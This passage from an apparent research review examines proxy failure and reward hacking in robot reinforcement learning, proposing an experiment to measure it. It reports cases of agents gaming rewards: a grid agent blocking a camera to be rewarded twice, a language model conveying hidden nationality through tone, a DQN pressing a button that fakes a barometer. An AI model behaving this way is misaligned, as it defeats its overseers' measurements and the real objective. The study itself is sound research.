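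Zhou and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to a ground-truth control. They trained the same starting policy either in their world model or directly in another simulator, RoboTwin, with the same reward model and algorithm. The table gives success rates from random starting positions.

| Training | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 70.7% | 72.7% |
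| In the world model | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Directly in RoboTwin, same number of simulator attempts | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| Directly in RoboTwin, until success levelled off | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Policies trained in the world model scored at most a few points lower than those trained directly in the simulator with unlimited attempts, and much higher than those trained directly with the same number of simulator attempts. If exploitation occurred, its effect was small. Zhou and colleagues' model was also good at predicting which policies would do well on a real robot. Across three tasks with two policies each, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97, but six pairs are too few to show how accurate the model's predictions would be for a policy trained to exploit it.

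Other results are also mixed. In *DexWAC* (2026), a policy for dexterous manipulation improved only from 65.5 to 67.75 per cent after 500 updates in a world model adapted with 50 recordings per task. The researchers suspect that exploitation may increase as training continues, especially when the robot picks the highest-rated of several proposed actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, found little difference between predicted and actual returns when a controller learned to swing a simulated two-link pendulum upright. The researchers think this was probably because the model predicted only a short way ahead and the controller replanned at every step.

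*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect both results. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. This resembles Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, but a less strict version of the definition allows a safe horizon, a rollout length within which exploitation can't occur. Like the theorem about hackable rewards, the proof shows that a misleading pair of policies exists, but not whether training will ever reach it.

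## How the speed of feedback and correction changes the result

Engineers repaired some of these proxies during training. Jiang and colleagues retrained their world model once, and Amigo and colleagues patched theirs in seven rounds. On the narrow view, such repairs are a reason to worry less about machines than about economies, where feedback is much slower. But "fast feedback" can refer to several lengths of time, which don't all offer the same protection.

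### Four lengths of time

Three lengths of time matter besides the evaluation window, which was only 2 milliseconds for Layzell's circuits. The delay is the time between a policy going wrong and when someone could first observe the damage to the true objective. The correction interval is the amount of optimisation between two repairs of the proxy, so training steps or attempts measure it better than hours. The adaptation time is how long the surroundings take to change their behaviour in response to the policy. Banks adapt by inventing a new kind of deposit, for example, while a drawer pulled by a robot does not adapt.

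| Case | Evaluation window | When the failure could show | Correction interval | Did the surroundings adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits that amplified radio signals | 2 milliseconds | As soon as someone used an oscilloscope | No correction reported | No |
| LQG controller | Long-run average on a model | When the real gain leaves the margin | One complete design | No |
| Bicycle that rode in circles | One movement | Within a lap | One training run | No |
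| Hand in front of the camera | 1 to 2 seconds | Only from another angle, or with depth cues | Probably short, with new comparisons throughout | Not reported |
| Reacher arm with a hidden button | 15 steps for the false reward | Within the same attempt | No correction | No |
| Arm that opened the wrong drawer | One attempt | At the end of the attempt | No correction in 5,040 attempts | No |
| Humanoid in a world model | One predicted frame | On the first real run | One of seven patching rounds | No |

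Each of those failed attempts ended with the wrong drawer visibly open, so the error could be detected almost immediately, but the reward model stayed fixed throughout training. Among the earlier cases, only the hide-and-seek teams trained against opponents that were also learning.

### How far a policy moves between corrections

A small model shows how these times interact. It is this report's own illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and does not describe any particular robot. Let x be the distance that training has moved a policy from its starting point, and let the policy's true value be

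x − 0.05x².

The true value rises from 0 to a peak of 5 at x = 10 and then falls. Its slope is 1 at the start, so the engineers fit a proxy with a slope of 1. Each training step moves the policy by 0.1 in the direction that increases the proxy. When the engineers refit the proxy, they measure the true slope at the policy's current position, and training follows that slope until the next refit.

If they refit every 20 steps, the policy moves 2 units between refits. In the worst case, they refit just before x = 10, while the slope is still slightly positive, and the policy continues almost to x = 12 before the next refit turns it back. Its true value there is 4.8, which is 0.2 below the peak. If they wait 300 steps before first refitting, the policy reaches x = 30, where its true value is −15, much worse than before training.

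A policy d units past the peak has lost 0.05d². The largest possible d is the distance it moves per step times the number of steps between refits.

| Movement per step | Steps between refits | Largest overshoot | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The largest loss depends on how far the policy changes between corrections. Training ten times as fast doesn't change it if the engineers also refit ten times as often, but makes it 100 times as great if they keep the old interval.

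A delay has much the same effect as a longer correction interval. Suppose the damage takes 50 steps to show, so each refit measures the slope where the policy was 50 steps earlier. With refits every 20 steps, the policy can overshoot by 7 units and lose 2.45. Even with a refit at every step, it could lose about 1.3.

Frequent correction also fails if the engineers' measurements miss the same harm as the proxy. Suppose they detect only half of the harm, so the value appears to be x − 0.025x². However often they refit, training pushes the policy towards x = 20, where the apparent value peaks but the true value has fallen back to 0. If they detect none of the harm, every refit gives a slope of 1 and training keeps increasing x. OpenAI's simulated hand had a similar problem until the researchers added depth cues.

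The model is optimistic in assuming that the true value changes smoothly. If it changed abruptly, as in Pan and colleagues' motorway simulator, a slope measured just before the change would give no warning.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their feedback at the start of training, they changed both when the reward model learned and which behaviour it learned from. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the timing in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their two tasks for a Franka arm were moving a carrot from a running conveyor to a plate and placing one shuttlecock on top of another.

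The reward model estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed, using the instruction and the five most recent observations. At the end of an attempt, it learns from the outcome. At earlier moments, it learns to match the estimate that a slightly older copy of itself makes one observation later. If the older copy gives a 60 per cent chance of success at the next observation, the model moves its current estimate towards 60 per cent. This spreads information about the outcome back to earlier moments in the attempt.

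The reward at each step is p − 1, where p is the estimated probability. Rewarding p itself could have led the arm to prolong its attempts. At a constant p of 0.8, an attempt of 100 steps would earn 80 points and one of 20 steps only 16. With p − 1, the longer attempt loses 20 points and the shorter one loses 4.

Wu and colleagues trained the reward model on 50 attempts by the starting policy and used that model to improve the policy. They then recorded 50 attempts by the improved policy, updated the reward model and trained the policy again. For comparison, they trained another reward model on all 100 recordings and used it without updates. Both procedures had the same amount of data and the same training budget. The table gives successes out of 50.

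| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 30 |
| After the first round | 35 | 38 |
| After the second round, with the updated reward model | 42 | 43 |
| Reward model trained once on all recordings | 36 | 39 |

Across both tasks, the policies with the updated reward model succeeded in 85 of 100 trials, compared with 75 of 100 for those with the fixed one. A rough 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from −1 to 21 percentage points, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance. Most of the difference came from unfamiliar conditions, such as objects in new positions, where the policies with the updated model succeeded in 33 of 45 trials and those with the fixed model in 25.

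Wu and colleagues measured only task success. They do not report whether the fixed reward kept rising while performance stalled, or whether either policy developed unwanted behaviors. The results therefore suggest that updating a reward model helps a robot learn, but they don't show that it prevents proxy failure.

A fixed reward model can also work well. On a group of long simulated tasks, Wu and colleagues kept their reward model fixed for 6,400 attempts, and success rose by 10.8 percentage points. With the same training budget, Robometer's rewards lowered success by 13.8 points. Neither model changed during training, so the difference came from the rewards, not from how often anyone corrected them.

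### Learning from old experience

One learning algorithm went wrong in a small simulated problem even though feedback arrived almost immediately. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) describes a dog that has to decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. The dog earns 8 points for a sunny walk without the coat and 4 for a rainy walk with it, and loses 8 if it chooses wrongly. High air pressure makes sunshine likely, and a barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten. The dog can give up 1 point either to wait for another reading or to press a button that sets the barometer to high without affecting the weather.

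After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 82 per cent, and walking without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After a button press, the chance is 50 per cent and the average is 0. When the reading is low, waiting for a genuine high reading is therefore better than pressing the button.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. A2C, which learns only from the behaviour of its current policy, found the waiting strategy in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. DQN, which learns from random samples of stored past experience, trained for five times as many episodes. It pressed the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05. When Ashton changed the task so that high and low pressure tended to persist, DQN again learned to press the button in every run, while A2C never did.

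Ashton suspects that the stored experience misled DQN because it did not record whether a high reading had come from the pressure or the button. If one in five of the stored high readings came from the button, a high reading would appear to be worth about 4.1 points on average. Pressing the button would then appear to gain about 3 points after the penalty for pressing it, when it actually loses 1. Learning from the current policy may avoid the mistake because any change in how often the dog presses the button soon affects the results.

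This explanation is a hypothesis, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and Ashton did not test whether DQN would succeed if its observations included the previous action. Wu and colleagues' arm also improved by learning from stored attempts, so using old data does not always cause problems.

This isn't reward hacking either, since the dog's reward matched the true objective. The proxy was the barometer reading, which predicted sunshine until the policy changed the reading directly. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal failure, like a heater placed beside a thermostat. The dog got the true result one step after leaving the house, but that didn't help DQN, because its training mixed results from genuine and false readings.

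### Shortening the span over which reward counts

Reinforcement learning normally gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. A policy can therefore learn to spend several steps interfering with its own measurement if this pays off in the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing that incentive. Their method trains each action on

immediate reward + approval,

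where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge whether the action looks sensible, without using its actual consequences. Later rewards do not affect the training of earlier actions, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero.

In one test, a simulated agent on a grid had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a block going in. Each block earned 1 point, and each step deducted 0.01. If the agent first pushed a block in front of the camera, it could put both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. It would earn 0.90 points if it took the proper route in 10 steps, and 1.70 if it used this trick in 30.

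Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task properly. When training counted only the next step, the agent pushed in one block as intended. As training counted more steps, the agent learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent now needed training to count more steps before it could do the task at all, but even with large errors, it performed well at some number of steps without blocking the camera.

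Layzell's short evaluation window made failure easier, whereas counting reward over a short span in training removes the credit for preparing a trick in advance. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short span does not help when a single action earns an undeserved reward. A shorter span would probably have made little difference to the simulated hand, because it looked successful for as long as it stayed in front of the object.

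The source of the approval also matters. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively. Their method prevented this when the approval came from a judgement of the text itself. When they instead passed the text to a frozen decision-maker and used the reward for its decision as approval, the model learned to convey nationality again, because the approval now depended on the same flawed reward that had caused the problem.

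These tests are a proof of principle and used a small grid and language models, not robots. One drawback of the method is that an overseer may fail to approve a good plan that looks strange. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems and advise better monitoring first.

### Surroundings that respond to each correction

The worked model assumed that the true value stayed the same while the engineers refitted the proxy, but in many social systems each correction also changes what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analysed models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

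Suppose an app predicts how many cars per minute will use a road. Without a forecast, 30 cars would come, but each predicted car deters half a car, so a forecast of 30 brings 15 cars. If engineers retrain the app on each result, it next predicts 15, and 22.5 cars come. The following forecast is 22.5, which brings 18.75 cars, and the forecast and the traffic both eventually settle at 20. But if each predicted car deters one car, a forecast of 30 brings no cars and a forecast of 0 brings 30, so the forecasts alternate between 30 and 0 indefinitely.

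Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model. The constant γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor, is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data changes. In the road example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if each predicted car deters less than one car. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if ε reaches γ/β. When it settles, the model fits the behaviour it produces, but another model might have a lower loss after people respond to it.

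The condition does not depend on how often the model is retrained. If drivers respond fully to each new forecast, retraining twice as often only makes the forecasts alternate twice as fast. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar condition for neural networks, based on changes in their predictions instead of their parameters.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can settle in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. In the road example with full deterrence, the first two rounds bring 0 and 30 cars. Forecasting their average, 15, brings exactly 15 cars. Earlier data can therefore steady a system that overreacts, although in Ashton's problem it may have hidden the effect of the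 button.

Most systems contain some things that respond to a model and many that do not. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data of which a share α does not respond, and relaxes the condition to

ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

If half the data does not respond, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity it could if all the data responded. If α, the share that does not respond, is close to 1, as for a robot arm alone with a drawer, the limit is so high that it hardly matters. Unresponsive surroundings, rather than fast feedback, are a good reason to expect correction to work better in machines than in economies.

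When people do respond, their speed relative to the engineers' also matters. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can write messages to get past it. If its operators retrain it every few hours and spammers change their messages only once a week, the spammers do better by choosing messages that will work after the filter is retrained.

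The slower side therefore leads and the faster side follows. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who agreed to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares and then returned to work. The company's fast response made this tactic possible. But in one standard classification problem, Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides do better when the people lead and the model follows. Their analysis assumes that one side updates much more often than the other.

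A technical system can also contain something that responds, if engineers train several networks together. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al., 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that generates training tasks automatically. One network, the adversary, creates the tasks, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. A large gap should indicate a task that is possible but not yet learned by the protagonist.

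Dharna and colleagues report a test of PAIRED on a simulated robot-control task in which the adversary could change a joint's resistance while an agent was moving. The adversary appeared to apply stronger forces to the protagonist and make the task easier for the antagonist. If the protagonist would score 60 and the antagonist 80 under equal conditions, the gap is 20. Reducing the protagonist's score to 10 widens the gap to 70 without teaching the protagonist anything useful.

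The researchers reported that training did not work in this setting, but they did not fully establish how the adversary told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agents may have moved differently enough for the adversary to identify them by position. The surroundings could adapt within a single attempt, so more frequent scoring by the same formula would not have helped. We can infer little from this case about systems without a second learner, but it shows that a system's surroundings can adapt even when no people are involved.

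### Whether fast feedback makes machines safe

Engineers can usually learn about a failure sooner than central bankers can, but a simulator speeds up training as well as feedback. A robot that takes ten steps a second completes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour day. A simulator that runs 1,000 times as fast completes 288 million in the same time. If engineers still inspect the policy only once a day, it can change much more between corrections than it would on the real robot.

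In the drawer experiment, gentler optimisation avoided most of the harm but also lost most of the improvement, so slowing training down is not a complete solution either. Quick feedback helps only if it measures the outcome that is getting worse, and the drawer policy's success rate did not measure that outcome.

A stronger protection is that engineers can often undo a mistake, whereas a central bank cannot return the economy to an earlier date. In the worked model, a policy that reaches x = 30 in a simulator does no lasting damage if the engineers have kept a copy from x = 10 and can tell that it is better. But to choose the right copy, they need a measure of the true objective that does not share the proxy's errors.

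Mistakes are also harder to undo once a robot works among people. Pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always gives way may start walking in front of it, and restoring the robot's earlier policy will not undo that habit.

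## What experiment would settle the question

The dispute over Goodhart's law in machines is about whether proxies can fail when nobody games the measure, and how often this happens in ordinary robot training. A single clean case would answer the first question. The second requires a failure rate, so researchers also need to count the projects in which nothing went wrong.

A clean experiment would use a physical machine with no person or second learner in the loop, measure the true objective separately, and include a ground-truth control. Layzell's work on radio circuits lacked that control. Luo and colleagues included one in their drawer experiment but trained their policies in simulation.

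### Why anecdotes cannot give a rate

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers, choosing them because the behaviour was surprising. Some describe successes, such as an unconventional winning move in the board game Go. They did not count the projects in which training went as planned, so the rate of proxy failure can't be calculated from the collection. If 20 of the accounts were proxy failures, the rate would be 10 per cent across 200 projects but 0.1 per cent across 20,000.

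The count of failures is also incomplete. Researchers remember a boat that circles a lagoon to collect points, but they could easily miss a robot arm that opens the wrong drawer more often while its success rate rises. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported cases suggest.

Dharna and colleagues say their collection demonstrates that a tendency towards unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI, but accounts chosen this way cannot show that. They have opened an online repository for new anecdotes, which will add more failures but no projects in which nothing unexpected happened. A tutorial, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", which may well be true but is a practitioner's impression rather than a count.

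### Surveys and audits that come closer

Knox and colleagues, who found flaws in nearly all the self-driving rewards they audited, also show why such failures are rarely documented. Only one of the ten papers they reviewed thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt. For the other nine, they had to get the missing details from the researchers. All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until training produced a satisfactory policy. A published reward is therefore usually the last of several versions, and readers rarely learn what went wrong with the earlier ones.

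In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 attempts by simulated agents in 15 environments to try to measure how common reward hacking is. Experts labelled 2,156 of the attempts. For the rest, the researchers counted an attempt as reward hacking if at least three of their six automatic detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, because the detectors label the patterns they are supposed to reveal. One detector's threshold is set to flag the most unusual tenth of its training data, so it would flag some attempts even if nothing were wrong. The researchers also built three of the environments to provoke reward hacking. The study is useful for testing detectors, but the share of attempts it counted as reward hacking can't be used as a failure rate for robots.

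*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares Eureka and similar methods on simulated robots. Of 67 policies trained on humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Scripted humanoids that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much, so a high score does not require anything like a human walk.

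The raters gave the lowest naturalness score in 70 of their 73 ratings of humanoid policies, so low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. Without a comparison group trained on natural movement, the count cannot show that optimisation caused the unnatural movement. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had completed its task (0.83).

Another result in the same paper is less subjective. A simulated robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Physical measurements like this are a better basis for establishing a rate than opinions about how a movement looks.

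### A register of training runs

Medical researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Robotics laboratories could do the same with training runs. Before each run, they would record the task, the proxy, the training budget and how they planned to measure the true objective. Afterwards they would report every result, including uninteresting ones. They would also record every revision of the reward, so that failures would count even if engineers soon fixed them. Researchers could then calculate separate failure rates for first attempts and repaired proxies.

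Opryshko and colleagues classify an update to a policy as reward hacking if it raises the return on the training reward but lowers the return on the intended one. A program could check this automatically, but the criterion would miss the drawer failure, because success rose there. Laboratories would therefore also have to list unwanted outcomes in advance and count them. Auditors could watch recordings from a random sample of runs to look for outcomes nobody had listed.

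If 5 per cent of runs fail, a register needs only about 460 runs to estimate the rate to within 2 percentage points. If no run out of 300 fails, the rate is probably below 1 per cent. Bias is a bigger problem than sample size, because the laboratories that volunteer may be the most careful ones. Some laboratories would also need to add ground-truth controls, perhaps for one run in ten, chosen at random, to distinguish proxy failures from failures caused by a hard task.

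### An experiment on physical robots

A controlled experiment could show what causes the failures. Suppose several identical robot arms, all starting from the same policy, learn to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A position sensor inside every drawer records the true outcome, and a separate sensor measures the force on the cabinet. The training program has no access to these readings. Each training run lasts 1,000 attempts and uses one of three proxies.

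| Proxy | What earns a reward | A fault it might have |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor | A rangefinder aimed at the cabinet detects something closer | The arm's elbow enters the beam |
| Hand-written formula | The gripper closes at the middle handle and pulls back | The gripper slips off and pulls back empty |
| Learned visual reward | A reward model judges that the task succeeded | The model confuses the drawers |

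Engineers who do not know the purpose of the study should build the proxies, since the sensor faults that Opryshko and colleagues planted cannot show how often faults arise on their own. The tasks should also be picked at random from a long list, because Luo and colleagues chose scenes that were likely to cause confusion.

The experimenters then vary how often the proxy is corrected. Some runs get no correction, some get one after 500 attempts, and some get one every 50 attempts. At each correction, a program takes the drawer sensors' readings for a few recent attempts and refits the proxy by a fixed procedure. The readings arrive immediately in half of the corrected runs and 200 attempts late in the other half. The final tests use new attempts whose readings are never used in training.

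Delay makes no difference if nobody corrects the proxy, so each proxy needs one group without correction and four that combine the two correction intervals with the two delays, which makes 15 groups for the three proxies. A sixteenth group, the ground-truth control, trains on the opening of the middle drawer with the same algorithm and budget.

Only the uncorrected groups can provide a clean case of Goodhart's law with a single learner, because a visual reward model that keeps learning from the policy's behaviour is a second learner, even if no person takes part. The corrected groups show whether repairs work.

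The experimenters should publish their predictions before training starts. They could base the predictions on Luo and colleagues' check, using about 120 attempts by the starting policy. They should also choose one main comparison in advance, because with 15 groups at least one is likely to differ from the control by chance.

### How many trials and training runs

On Luo and colleagues' physical arm, wrong-object failures occurred in about 24 per cent of trials after training on the reward model and 10 per cent after training on the true objective. The number of independent trials each group needs to tell these rates apart is

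n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.24 − 0.10)² ≈ 109,

or about 110. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. If the real rates were 10 and 17 per cent, each group would need about 370 trials.

These figures assume that every trial is independent, but trials of policies from the same training run share whatever that run happened to learn. If experimenters test each run m times, they have to multiply the number of trials by

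1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike the trials from one run are. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all end the same way. The table assumes 40 trials per run.

| ρ | Multiplier | Trials per group | Training runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 110 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 1.78 | 196 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 325 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 4.90 | 539 | 14 |
| 1 | 40 | 4,400 | 110 |

Luo and colleagues' results are reassuring about ρ. Their three policies trained on the reward model opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials, and the three controls did so 3, 5 and 4 times. Counts from independent trials would normally vary more than that. But three runs per group are too few to rule out an occasional bad failure. One of Opryshko and colleagues' ten Ant runs exploited the frozen reward model. If one run in ten fails like that, an experiment with three runs has a 73 per cent chance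 of seeing no failures. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one requires 29 runs.

Some language-model training is even closer to all or nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic graders, lists a case in which performance collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. In such a case, experimenters need more training runs, because testing the same policy another hundred times adds very little information.

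### Cost, wear and safety

With nine runs per group, the drawer experiment would need 144 training runs and about 150,000 attempts, including the tests. At one minute per attempt, this would take about 2,500 hours on one arm, or 31 eight-hour days on ten. The cabinets would also need motors to close the drawers after every attempt.

Most researchers avoid such costs by training in simulation. *AtomicRL* (2026) moves reinforcement learning for long tasks from physical robots to simulators because real attempts and resets are expensive. *RM-RL* (2025) notes that collecting large amounts of data on a robot is also risky. A review, *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), notes that training on real robots is costly but exposes them to the conditions they will meet in use.

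Wear can also distort the results. *ReDex* (2026) lists gradual hardware degradation among the real-world variations that a policy trained in simulation must handle. If all the control runs came last, the effect of loose drawer runners could be mistaken for an effect of the reward. The experimenters should therefore mix runs from all the groups in random order and rotate the groups among the arms.

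The arms would need a force limit that stops an attempt before anything breaks, but the limit would also prevent the most dangerous exploits, such as the crushing force on the simulated patient. Every group should have the same limit, and the experimenters should count each emergency stop as an outcome.

### Reinforcement learning on real robots so far

Lee and colleagues came close to part of this design when they tested their reward model, RoboReward, on a real WidowX arm. The arm had two tasks, opening a drawer and moving a toy monkey onto a towel. They trained it with three rewards: a person's verdict on whether each attempt succeeded, RoboReward's scores, and scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

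| Reward used in training | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The comparison has two of the hardest ingredients to obtain, a true reward (the person's verdict, which serves as the control) and training entirely on hardware. However, with only 20 trials each, the gap between 75 and 50 per cent could be due to chance. The table also counts only successes, and the success rate can be the same for a policy that learns slowly from noisy scores and one that has learned to exploit them.

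Liang and colleagues provide better evidence of how a faulty reward can misdirect a real robot's training. They trained a robot arm for 10,000 steps in 45 minutes or less, with people intervening only to reset the scene. RoboReward, one of the two learned rewards they compared, gave high scores for picking up the wrong object, which also ended attempts early. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent after training with the other reward, Robometer, but stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. The comparison did not include a policy trained on the true outcome or report how often the arm picked up the wrong object.

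The training runs were also short. Lee and colleagues used 6,000 steps per run, or about 86 attempts if each lasted the maximum 70 steps, compared with 5,040 attempts per run in Luo and colleagues' simulations. A short run is less likely to find a rare exploit. But both hardware studies left the policy's network unchanged and trained only the choice of random numbers it started from. When Luo and colleagues did something similar in simulation, the arm soon opened the wrong drawer in most attempts, so even a short run on hardware might reveal a severe failure.

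Wu and colleagues came closest to testing the correction interval when they compared updated and fixed reward models on a Franka arm, but they measured only success. Without inventing a new method, an experimenter could combine Liang and colleagues' nearly automatic training, Lee and colleagues' true reward, and Luo and colleagues' count of unwanted outcomes.

### Results that would count against each view

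If the narrow view is right, most proxies that competent engineers write should produce only a few more failures than the ground-truth control. Where a proxy does fail, one or two corrections should remove the excess. The results would count against the view if most of the proxies produced clearly more failures than the control, and continued to do so with corrections every 50 attempts. Both sides should approve the engineers and their proxies before training begins, because a defender of the view could otherwise blame such a result on incompetent engineers.

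If the general view is right, the uncorrected groups should produce more unwanted outcomes than the control, and the gap should widen as training continues. If the gap is already there after 50 attempts and never grows, the proxy is a poor training signal, and optimisation pressure is not making it worse. Longer correction intervals and delayed readings should also widen the gap. If they make no difference, that would refute the argument that fast feedback protects machines, but not the general view.

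The result that would count most against the general view is a long series of runs in which imperfect proxies caused no harm. Suppose 300 runs cover many tasks, the proxy scores rise substantially in all of them, and the hidden sensors confirm that every proxy makes errors. If unwanted outcomes are no more common than in the controls, Skalse and colleagues' theorem would still be true, but robot designers would have little reason to worry about it. Supporters of the general view could reply that harder optimisation would have found the errors, so they too should state beforehand how many attempts it would take for them to accept that a proxy has held up.
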